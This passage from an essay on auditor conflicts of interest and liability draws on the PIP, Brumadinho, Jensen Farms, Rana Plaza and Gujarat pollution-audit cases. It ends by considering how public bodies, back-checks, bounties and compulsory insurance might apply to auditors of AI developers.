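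Some women have won larger sums. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that in February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to their lawyers. Three months later, the Cour de cassation found a contradiction in the Aix court's 2021 judgment, which had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold from April 2001 although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. It also found that the Paris court's starting date was too late, because PIP had bought no NuSil gel in 2004. Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, the courts still had not settled how much TÜV Rheinland owed or to whom.

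Langenbucher attributes the different outcomes in Germany and France to the Court of Justice's decision to leave liability to national law. That is part of the reason, but the courts also disagreed about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. Under the EU ruling, a notified body must investigate further if there is evidence of a problem. The French courts found that evidence in the purchasing records, while the German court accepted that the auditors could trust the documents PIP gave them. Courts could therefore reach different results even if every EU country adopted the same liability rule.

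Both countries have since become more open to such claims. In 2020 the German court accepted that patients might be able to sue a notified body in tort, depending on the facts. The Cour de cassation allowed women to claim for the anxiety of living with the implants. It also allowed claims by victims outside the EU, because the European safety mark inspires confidence there too. Many of the plaintiffs live in Venezuela. A certifier of products sold worldwide could therefore be liable to something close to the "indeterminate class" that worried Cardozo.

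A certifier doesn't necessarily bear such costs itself. TÜV Rheinland's annual report, *Unternehmensbericht 2025* (2026), shows that the company set aside €216.0 million in 2025 for ongoing court cases, which the report's discussion of the year's results does not name. The company recorded an equal amount as due from its insurers, so the charge had no net effect on profit. Without insurance, it would have wiped out nearly all of that year's €218.9 million profit before tax. Unless the insurers raise their prices or demand better audits, the certifier has much less reason to fear a claim.

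### Did the rulings change how certifiers work?

The clearest change in practice since the PIP scandal is that notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers. The scandal explains this change better than the lawsuits do. Langenbucher describes the rules as following the court decisions, but one of the two regulations the paper cites dates from September 2013, two months before the first French ruling against TÜV Rheinland and more than three years before the Court of Justice ruled. The other was adopted in April 2017, soon after the Court of Justice ruling, but legislators had been negotiating it since 2012.

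The 2017 regulation requires an unannounced visit at least once every five years. PIP used the unauthorised gel for more than seven years, so the rule would have required at least one surprise visit in that time. If the French courts were right that one visit would have exposed the fraud, the rule would have stopped it earlier, though possibly only after several years.

Legislators could write this rule on surprise visits because they had learned from PIP which check was missing. A regulator can find out whether a visit took place without waiting for someone to be hurt, which is an advantage over the threat of damages. The rule could also simplify later lawsuits, because a notified body that skipped a required visit would struggle to claim it had taken reasonable care. But a surprise visit only gives auditors a better chance of finding a problem, which they still have to report to a client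 that is paying them.

### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining waste dam owned by the company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed about 270 people. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from TÜV Rheinland, had certified that the dam was stable.

In this case the inspectors allegedly knew about the problem. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* says that TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam fell short of the required safety factor, a measure of how much stronger a structure is than it needs to be to stand. It says they then switched to a faulty calculation method that let the dam pass, instead of refusing to certify it.

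There is also evidence of pressure from Vale. After the collapse, one of the engineers who had vouched for the dam told Brazilian police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign the declaration or not. He said he took this as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract. He was under investigation at the time and had a reason to shift the blame, so his account needs support from other evidence. But if his account is true, Vale implicitly made the kind of threat that is possible when a company pays its own auditor.

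The threat of damages should have been unusually strong here, because nobody can hide a dam's collapse and the certifier's name is on record. About 1,400 claimants, including the municipality of Brumadinho, are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for 3.2 billion reais, or around €600 million, according to their lawyers (Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026)). If the inspectors had thought the dam had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, a claim of that size would have made the expected cost of signing €6 million, not counting the deaths.

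However, the engineers who decided whether to sign would not have paid that money themselves. It was also unclear whether a German company would have to pay for its Brazilian subsidiary's declaration. And the engineers may have believed that the dam would hold, in which case they would have thought any penalty unlikely, however large.

The legal response has been slow. The Munich court held its first hearing in September 2021, in a case brought by the municipality and one victim's family (Reuters, *Germany's TÜV Süd "shirking responsibility" over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears*, 2021). It held three more days of hearings in May 2026. The claimants' lawyers said afterward that the court would examine TÜV SÜD's liability in more detail and hear technical experts and witnesses (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). TÜV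 SÜD expressed condolences after the collapse but did not offer compensation or accept responsibility. Vale, by contrast, agreed in 2021 to pay about 37.7 billion reais in reparations.

Criminal cases are also under way in both countries. State prosecutors in Brazil charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people in February 2020, but a dispute over which courts should hear the case lasted until December 2022. ECCHR's *Factsheet Brumadinho* (2026), from a human rights organisation in Berlin, says hearings began in February 2026 and are scheduled to run until May 2027. Prosecutors in Munich said in May 2026 that they expected to finish their investigation by the end of the year or in early 2027, almost eight years after the collapse.

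### A farm that scored 96 per cent

Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, hired the auditing company Primus Labs in 2010 and 2011 because its distributor asked for an audit. Primus gave the work to a subcontractor, whose auditor visited in July 2011 and rated the farm "superior", with a score of 96 per cent. Within weeks, the farm's melons caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed 33 people (AP's *Farmers Tied to Listeria Outbreak Sue Auditor* (2013)).

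The auditor had seen several of the problems. According to a congressional report summarised by Food Engineering, the farm washed its melons with chlorinated water in 2010 but had stopped by 2011. The auditor wrote on the front page of the audit report that the farm used no antimicrobial wash. He or she also recorded wood on the packing tables, doors left open during work and no hot water for washing hands. In Food Safety News' *The Primus Audit and its Failures and Victims' Allegation* (2014), victims complain that the farm lost 10 points for having no hot water when it should have failed automatically.

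A scoring system like this can hide a serious danger. If a farm loses 10 points and still scores 96 per cent, the audit must have at least 250 points available, so the farm can offset one dangerous defect by doing well on dozens of minor questions. A buyer who looks only at the score won't learn about the defect, even though the auditor recorded it.

Victims sued Primus in several states, and in October 2013 the farm's owners sued it too. Lawyers for the victims later took over the owners' case and agreed to divide any settlement among their clients, according to barfblog, a food safety site. The owners' case partly avoids the question of whether an auditor owes anything to people who didn't hire it, because the farm had hired Primus and could sue over a careless audit.

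According to Food Safety Magazine, Primus asked the court to dismiss the owners' case, arguing that it had no control over the production and sale of the melons. The argument has some merit, because the farm could have fixed its washing system without an auditor's complaint. But an auditor can be at fault without being the main cause of the harm, and Primus could have withheld the high score that helped the farm sell its melons. Walmart, which had sold some of the melons, settled with 23 victims' families in 2014.

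Timothy Lytton, an American law professor, has argued that courts should hold food auditors liable for negligence. Auditors compete for clients who want cheap inspections and high scores, and the threat of damages would give them a reason to resist that pressure. The Jensen case suits this argument well because the auditor's own report recorded the problems. A jury would not have to guess what a more thorough auditor might have found, only decide whether a reasonable auditor could call such a farm "superior". Courts are also generally more willing to recognise a duty to prevent physical injury than a duty to prevent financial loss, the kind of harm at issue in *Ultramares*.

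The early rulings in the victims' cases worried lawyers. Carvajal (2014), in *FSMA and Auditor Liability*, advised food companies to think carefully about how they carry out and use audits. There is less evidence that auditors became stricter. In August 2013, while victims were still pursuing claims over the melons, Primus gave a score of more than 95 per cent to a Californian farm whose lettuce was the likely source of an E. coli outbreak two months later. Food Safety News' *Auditor Gave Positive Food Safety Reviews to Farms Later Linked to Outbreaks* (2014) reports that at least 33 people fell ill. But even a well-run farm can have an outbreak, and one case can't show whether Primus's scores had changed overall.

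### The Rana Plaza collapse

The Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, housed several clothing factories. It collapsed in 2013, killing 1,130 people and injuring 2,520. The Canadian retailer Loblaw had bought clothes made there and hired the French company Bureau Veritas to inspect one of the factories in 2011 and 2012. Both times Loblaw chose a "basic social audit", which covered some aspects of workplace safety but not the building's strength or compliance with building codes, according to *Das v George Weston*, a case summary.

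Victims and their families asked an Ontario court to let them bring a class action against Loblaw and Bureau Veritas. The court refused in 2017, and an appeal court agreed in 2018. The judges decided that the law of Bangladesh applied and that most of the claims were too late under it, and they thought the rest were bound to fail (Pitel, 2018, *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim*). The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal, so Bureau Veritas paid the victims nothing in this case.

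Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff (2017), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action*, stress how limited the two audits were. Their firm represented Bureau Veritas, but the point is serious, because an inspector that agreed to check working conditions can't easily be called negligent for not testing concrete. The workers, however, had no say in what the audits covered, and someone who heard that an inspector had visited twice might well have assumed the building was safe.

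Loblaw, the factory's customer, paid for the audit rather than the factory. It had less reason than the factory's owner to want problems hidden, yet the audit it bought left out the danger that killed people. Making inspectors liable for careless work would not have changed that. It might even encourage them to offer narrower audits, since they can't be blamed for missing what they never agreed to check. Only a rule about what a safety audit must include would prevent such omissions.

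### Was weak liability to blame?

None of these inspectors faced a clear and immediate threat of having to compensate strangers when they did their work, so the cases can't show that strong liability fails. No appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable over PIP until 2021 (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021), and TÜV SÜD has spent years contesting whether it owes anything. The cases are also a biased sample, because when an inspector refuses to certify a dangerous dam and the owner repairs it, there is no disaster or lawsuit to study.

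But weak liability doesn't fully explain what happened at PIP, because the missing check was cheap. Suppose a certifier in 2004 believed one client in 1,000 was hiding a similar fraud, and that if it missed the fraud, it would have an even chance of paying €39 million 17 years later. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, avoiding that loss would be worth about €5,300 for each client it checked. Comparing a client's purchases of one material with its production should usually cost less than that.

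Even slow and uncertain liability could therefore have made the check worthwhile, provided the certifier weighed the risk this way and wasn't relying on insurance to pay. TÜV Rheinland's auditors seem to have missed the gap because they followed a routine and trusted a client they knew well. This fits Pritchard's doubts about whether damages influence individual auditors' judgment. A larger penalty would have helped only if it led TÜV Rheinland to change that routine, for example by sending auditors who had never dealt with PIP.

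The threat of damages is more likely to work when the inspector already knows about the danger, as the engineers at Brumadinho allegedly did and the auditor at Jensen Farms partly did. A prompt, predictable penalty could have given them a reason to refuse a certificate or give a lower score.

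## Would it work better to change who hires, pays and checks the auditor?

Liability can outweigh an auditor's conflict of interest without removing it, but governments can also reduce the conflict itself. In the earlier reporting example, the penalty had to exceed $100 million to outweigh the $10 million in fees the auditor would lose by reporting honestly. If someone other than the client chose and paid the auditor, it would lose almost nothing by being honest, and a small penalty could be enough. If someone else regularly repeated the auditor's measurements, false reports would also be more likely to be exposed.

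Four economists tested both changes together in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly chose which factories would get the new kind of audit, so their results are much easier to interpret than those of most studies of auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

A scheme that the Gujarat High Court introduced in 1996 requires factories that could pollute heavily to be audited every year. At the time of the experiment, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator.

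The regulator could already withdraw these auditors' certification for filing false reports and void their reports on other plants, but it hardly checked their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

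The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 under the old system and moved 233 to a new one for 2009 and 2010. It differed in four ways:

- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Central payment: a fund that the researchers had raised paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
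- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

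Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for particulates (dust and soot), and that 73 per cent of the plants were at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. The colleges found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in that range.

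Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the new one, a fall of roughly 80 per cent. Some misreporting probably continued, because auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and firms that did so reported more violations at plants under the new one. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. This partly answers Pritchard's doubt that incentives can change the judgment of auditors who identify with their clients. But Gujarat auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, so they had less time to grow close to the managers than financial auditors do.

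The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, reports a 28 per cent fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

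The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found the plant less than 50 per cent over a limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found it more than tenfold over. More honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

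Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of about $7,300.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much any one of the four changes achieved, or whether central payment would work by itself, because the researchers introduced all four as a package. They had too few plants to test each separately, and they expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but faced no back-checks could simply keep the extra money. A firm known for leniency would still attract more clients if back-checks were introduced without random assignment.

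Central payment mainly removes a reason for auditors to hide problems, but it gives them little reason to look for any, since a flat fee is the same however hard they work. Of the two parts of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, finding a problem and reporting it, central payment improves the chance of reporting more. Back-checks can improve both, because they can expose auditors who never took a reading as well as those who falsified one.

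The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, so its effect can be partly separated from theirs. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system gradually fell, probably because the plants were cleaning up. At the start of the second year, it jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, while reported pollution under the old system did not. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. This evidence is weaker than the main results because the bonus began everywhere at the same time. The researchers also reassigned auditors to plants that year and showed them how the formula scored their earlier readings, so some of the jump may have come from the new assignments or the feedback.

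The bonus put a small amount of these auditors' money at risk. The least accurate earned 17,500 rupees ($350) less per audit than the most accurate, even if nobody had been harmed or won a lawsuit. These frequent, moderate penalties resemble the system that worked better in the laboratory experiments by Burton and colleagues. The bonus also discouraged false alarms, because an auditor that exaggerated pollution would report readings further from the back-check, whereas damages and the 2010 reform of credit rating mainly penalised missed problems.

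However, even the least accurate auditors earned more than the usual market fee. They may have worried less about the bonus than about losing such well-paid work.

### Making the change permanent

Gujarat's regulator approved a reform in 2012 but introduced it only in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the experiment. The reform included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecking by academic auditors, but 3ie doesn't list an accuracy bonus. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can choose who examines a plant. The plants pay the fixed fee, which suggests that a client can fund its own audit as long as it can't pick the auditor or negotiate the price.

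The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that its effects could weaken if back-checkers began colluding with auditors. Back-checkers need supervision too, though they have less reason to be lenient if the plants don't choose them.

India's national audit rules, adopted in August 2025, also use random selection. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they bar auditors from examining projects with which they have financial, family or past consulting ties. But the rules let a government official's findings override the auditor's, with written reasons and a senior official's approval. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* objects that this replaces one opaque decision-maker with another, especially since nobody has to publish the audit reports. The objection is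 strongest when the government owns the polluting company, because the official then also has a conflict of interest. Publishing both sets of findings would at least let outsiders see when an official had overruled an auditor.

### Inspecting financial auditors

The United States checks its financial auditors without changing who hires them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board. Its inspectors mostly review an auditor's files, which is a looser check than measuring the same chimney's emissions again.

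Some foreign governments have refused to let the board inspect local auditors whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons for AI from other kinds of audit, cites a comparison of auditors the board could and could not inspect. Those it could inspect gave going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and they allowed less manipulation of profits. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so the gap probably didn't come from long-standing differences between countries.

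As with liability, auditors might issue more warnings just to protect themselves. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) examines this for audits of internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. When inspectors found more deficiencies in these audits, auditors responded by giving more adverse opinions, and gave them to companies that deserved them. Fees also rose, as we would expect if the auditors were doing more work. The study compares changes across firms and over time, which helps rule out explanations based on permanent differences between firms or events that affected all of them. It provides better evidence that the warnings were accurate than most of the liability studies do.

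Inspections can also improve audits by driving out bad auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research that found that lower-quality firms left the market after inspections began. But inspectors kept finding many deficiencies, so inspections haven't solved the problem. Public pressure on the firms is also limited, because the board doesn't publish certain defects if a firm fixes them within 12 months.

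The board's recent history shows how politics can weaken a public inspector. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, which oversees it. The provision failed in the Senate. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 per cent, and by early 2026 it had replaced most of the board's members. A smaller budget won't necessarily make inspections worse, but auditors have less reason to be careful if they expect fewer inspections.

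### Who should choose an AI auditor?

Raji and colleagues argue that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund should pay them. They point to HireVue, which sells AI for assessing job candidates. HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, controlled its scope and publicity, and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. The audit covered the documents for one assessment and didn't independently test HireVue's data or models.

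Raji and colleagues draw evidence from several industries besides pollution control. Car owners tend to avoid emissions-testing stations that fail their vehicles, which rewards lenient stations. In nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories, inspectors were more lenient at factories they had audited before. Raji and colleagues therefore also propose an oversight board like the PCAOB, which could discipline bad auditors, stop auditors from selling other services to their clients and require developers to change auditors periodically. Congress could attach similar conditions to the licences that several bills would give IVOs.

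Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compare four types of auditor. The table gives their idealised description of each:

| Type of auditor | Main influence on its independence | Staff and money | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Public scrutiny | Slow to adjust | Grows if the public cares about the risk |
| Firm that a public body appoints | Hopes good work will win it more appointments | Slowed by tendering | Specialist |
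| Firm that the developer selects | Hopes leniency will win it more contracts | Flexible | Specialist |
| Developer's own staff | The developer's interests | Directly available | Knows the product |

Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems, mainly in the United States, in areas such as aviation, medical software and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when failures could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were uncertain, and when audits were costly or involved sensitive information. They conclude that public bodies or their appointees should handle the most critical AI tests, especially those that involve looking inside a model. Private firms under public oversight could check governance, most security measures and standard test scores.

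This division of work is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that it produces better audits. Stein and colleagues examined who audits each industry and assumed that arrangements work well when they suit the risks. Governments may also have taken over auditing in dangerous industries for historical or political reasons.

Stein and colleagues suggest paying for audits with a mix of public money and industry fees. If the money were pooled in a fund, developers could still bear most of the cost, but none of them could punish an auditor by withholding its fee. Whoever controlled the fund would have the influence that clients have now. If developers controlled it, auditors would have the same reason to please them. Even if the government controlled it, a few large developers that supplied most of the money could press for cheaper and narrower audits.

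### Back-checking an AI audit

A back-check needs a second measurement that is at least as trustworthy as the first. This works well for a pollutant, and it could work for an AI developer's test scores if a second team can run the same tests on the same model. A claim that a model has no dangerous flaw is harder to back-check, because both teams may miss the same flaw.

This is especially likely if auditors use AI systems to do the checking. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, whether it shares components such as the underlying model with the system it audits, and whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence. An auditor gets the top grade for control only if someone other than the developer appoints and pays it. The audit's overall grade is the lowest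 of the three, so changing who pays can't make up for blind spots the auditor shares with the system.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula for the chance that two systems miss the same fault. If each misses it with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose an AI auditor and an AI back-checker each miss 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9 per cent of faults escape both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 19.5 per cent escape. If they always miss the same faults, the back-checker finds nothing the auditor missed. Adding more copies doesn't help much, because at a correlation of 0.5, no number of AI auditors is worth more than two independent ones.

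### Rewarding auditors who find unsafe systems

Governments could also pay AI auditors for what they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses game theory to compare two ways of doing this in a market of private firms that check AI companies. A "bounty" pays a firm only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays the firm by default but withholds the money if the government finds that the firm missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

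Bounties seem like an obvious way to encourage thorough checks, but they can fail if AI companies adjust to their auditors. Suppose a developer is careful when its auditor is thorough and cuts corners when it isn't. With a reward of $1 million, and assuming that the government discovers every miss, the auditor earns the following:

| Auditor | What the developer does | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
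|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Acts safely | Nothing | $1 million |
| Careless | Cuts corners, and the auditor misses it | Nothing | Nothing |

The thorough auditor earns no more than the careless one under the bounty, although its work made the developer safer, but it earns $1 million more under the vigilant incentive. The vigilant incentive puts only the auditor's own fee at risk, so it avoids the problem of auditors that can't pay large damages. But it gives auditors no reason to be thorough if the government never discovers what they missed. If the government discovered only one miss in ten, the careless auditor would earn $900,000 on average, and being thorough would pay only if it cost less than $100,000 extra. A vigilant incentive therefore needs good back-checks. It should also penalise false alarms, or auditors might protect their fees by calling every system unsafe.

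### What public control costs

Public bodies need enough staff to do this work. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with a large AI industry might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, and that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen. They call these figures rough and base them on a US market worth $25 billion in 2024, so the industry's later growth would raise them. Reform can also be slow. Gujarat took about three years to introduce a change that its regulator had already approved, and a similar delay would matter more for AI because models change much faster than textile mills.

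Expertise is another problem. The US government's standards institute tested facial recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups, until outside researchers drew attention to the issue. It later found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji and colleagues also cite research in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the rules. Training and peer review made inspectors more consistent, so this weakness depends partly on money and management.

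Random assignment can also give auditors work outside their expertise. Any certified auditor in Gujarat could take a standard pollution sample, but a specialist in cybersecurity may know little about biological weapons. A regulator could instead draw at random from the firms qualified for each test. But if only one or two firms qualify, the developer will know which to expect and could offer them other work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning about a client is expensive. This saves money but gives the auditor and client more time to grow close.

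### When liability and regulation work better together

These weaknesses are reasons to keep liability even where a public body chooses or inspects auditors. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation works better when the people who cause harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a lawsuit, while liability works better when those people know more about the risk than a regulator does. Liability can also be cheaper to run, since courts act only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

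Damages alone are too weak an incentive for auditors, but an auditor can often tell which clients are risky better than a regulator can. In a second 1984 article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell showed that combining liability with regulation is generally better in such situations, and that the best legal minimum is then lower than it would be without liability.

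For example, suppose that half of all clients have a 1 per cent chance of a defect and half have a 10 per cent chance. As in the earlier testing example, a missed defect does $1 billion of harm, and each $1 million of work halves the chance of missing it. Auditors know which clients are riskier, but the regulator doesn't and must set the same minimum for all. Auditors are strictly liable, but people trace only half the misses to them. The results are as follows:

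| Rule | Work on a safer client | Work on a riskier client | Average cost of work and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of $5.3 million, no liability | $5.3 million | $5.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Liability, no minimum | $1.8 million | $5.1 million | $6.3 million |
| Liability and a minimum of $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $5.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Best possible | $2.8 million | $6.1 million | $5.9 million |

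Without liability, the best single minimum is $5.3 million, but it requires too much work for safer clients and too little for riskier ones. With liability, the regulator can set a lower minimum that stops auditors from neglecting safer clients, and rely on the threat of damages to make them work harder on riskier ones. If the regulator kept the minimum at $5.3 million, liability would add nothing, because the minimum would already require more work than the threat of damages alone would induce.

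The same pattern appears in data on US auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* covers 34,559 yearly observations of companies between 2005 and 2019. It finds that pressure from inspectors and the risk of lawsuits were each associated with better audits, but that this risk mattered less where inspectors applied more pressure. The study measures pressure from inspectors by the deficiencies they found, and the risk of lawsuits by the lawsuits investors filed. Bad audits can also cause both, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

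Regulation can make liability more effective too. A back-check can reveal a bad audit before anyone gets hurt, and its records can help victims prove that the auditor was careless. Lawsuits provide some protection if a government cuts its inspectors' budget.

But the two can also conflict. If a regulator sets the same fee for every audit, an auditor that could owe large damages will want to avoid the riskiest developers, who most need a good audit. The auditor may leave the market if the regulator makes it accept them. The regulator would have to either pay more for riskier audits, which means judging each developer's risk before the audit, or limit the damages an assigned auditor could owe.

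## Would an insurer make a better auditor?

Insurers assess how risky a client is before they set a price, and they lose money if they misjudge the risk. An insurer that inspects its own client is an at-risk auditor with unusually high exposure, because it pays for a covered loss even if its inspection was careful.

### Insuring a company's accounts

In 2002 Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed that companies insure investors against errors in their accounts. He doubted that larger damages alone would fix the auditor's conflict of interest. They might drive audit firms out of business, and they wouldn't help investors tell a sound company from the next Enron in advance. Ronen (2003), in *Financial Statement Insurance*, sets out how his alternative would work:

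1. A company asks an insurer for a quote.
2. The insurer sends someone, most likely the future auditor, to assess how likely the accounts are to be wrong and how much investors could lose.
3. The insurer offers a maximum amount of cover, at a premium that includes the cost of the audit.
4. Shareholders vote to buy the maximum, to buy a different amount that the managers recommend, or to buy nothing. The company publishes the offer and the decision.
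5. An auditor from the insurer's approved list examines the accounts, and the insurer pays it.
6. If the auditor gives a clean opinion, the insurer must issue the policy. It then compensates investors, up to the limit, if the accounts turn out to be misstated.

The published premium would show investors how risky the insurer thinks the accounts are. Suppose two companies each buy $500 million of cover, and each premium includes $2 million for the audit. If one pays a premium of $6 million and the other pays $14 million, the insurer expects claims of about $4 million from the first and $12 million from the second, leaving aside its own costs and profit. Managers who wanted a lower premium would have to produce more reliable accounts.

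When the company being audited pays the auditor, the auditor may be lenient to keep its customer. In Ronen's scheme, the customer is an insurer that loses money if the accounts are wrong, so wanting to keep the customer gives the auditor a reason to be careful. The insurer would also give the auditor work at other companies, and the auditor could lose all of it after one expensive failure.

Insurers might push auditors to be too cautious. Ronen replied that investors can also lose money by selling shares when the accounts make a company look worse than it is. If these sellers could claim compensation as buyers do, the insurer would pay for errors in both directions and would want accurate accounts. This would avoid the one-sided penalties that seem to have made credit rating agencies defensive. But Ronen acknowledged that sellers had brought fewer claims than buyers, so the balance would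 depend on sellers using their right to claim.

An insurer that discovers an old error might also hide it to avoid paying. Ronen argued that a serious error would probably come out eventually, after more investors had bought shares at the inflated price, and that the insurer would then owe more. But if waiting doubles the claims, hiding the error still lowers the insurer's expected payout whenever the chance of later discovery is below half.

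The company also chooses its insurer. The insurer could go easy on the accounts in return for selling the company other policies at a high price, much as audit firms have used cheap audits to win consulting work. Ronen proposed publishing every premium the company pays. He also suggested that insurers buy options that pay out when accounts prove false, to protect themselves against very large claims. This would make more cover available, but the sellers of the options would bear those losses, so the insurer would have less reason to pay for a thorough audit.

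### Why nobody offered it

In an article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014), *The Economist* called the idea "the most elegant solution" to auditors' failures. But it noted that no insurer had offered such cover voluntarily, and suggested that new regulation might be needed.

*Choosing Gatekeepers*, a 2004 article by Cunningham, proposed that Congress let companies try the scheme if their investors agreed. The insurance would replace the liability of both the auditor and the company, while directors, lawyers and underwriters would remain liable. One legal obstacle was that US states regulate insurance and the federal government regulates securities, so legislators would have to reconcile the two systems. They would also have to make sure that insurers stayed solvent, since one insurer's failure could leave investors in many companies without protection.

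Managers also had reasons not to take part. In PropertyCasualty360's *Can Insurance Solve The Auditing Dilemma?* (2002), supporters of the scheme conceded that tension with a more demanding auditor might make managers more risk-averse. A company that asked for a quote could also get a bad one and have to publish it. If most companies had bought cover, investors would have been suspicious of those that hadn't, but while nobody had it, companies lost nothing by staying out. A voluntary scheme can therefore fail to start even if most investors would benefit from it.

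### Making AI developers buy insurance

Weil, a law professor, wants to make insurance compulsory for AI developers and have the insurer do the work of an IVO. He would add this requirement to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. He argues that an IVO chosen by a developer gains by being lenient, while an insurer needs to be accurate. An insurer that charges too little for the risk pays more in claims than it collects, and one that charges too much loses the developer's business to a competitor.

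The insurer would base the premium on things it can observe before any loss, such as how much computing power went into a model, how the model performed in safety tests and how widely people use it. It would charge more when it was unsure of the risk, so a developer could save money by letting it look more closely. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would do a new assessment when the developer made a large change, such as a new training run or publishing a model for anyone to download. Between assessments, the insurer would still have money at risk, so it would have a reason to keep monitoring the developer and insist that the developer fix problems.

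Insurance would have to be compulsory because judgment-proof developers have little reason to buy enough of it. Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but it wouldn't have to decide which models were safe.

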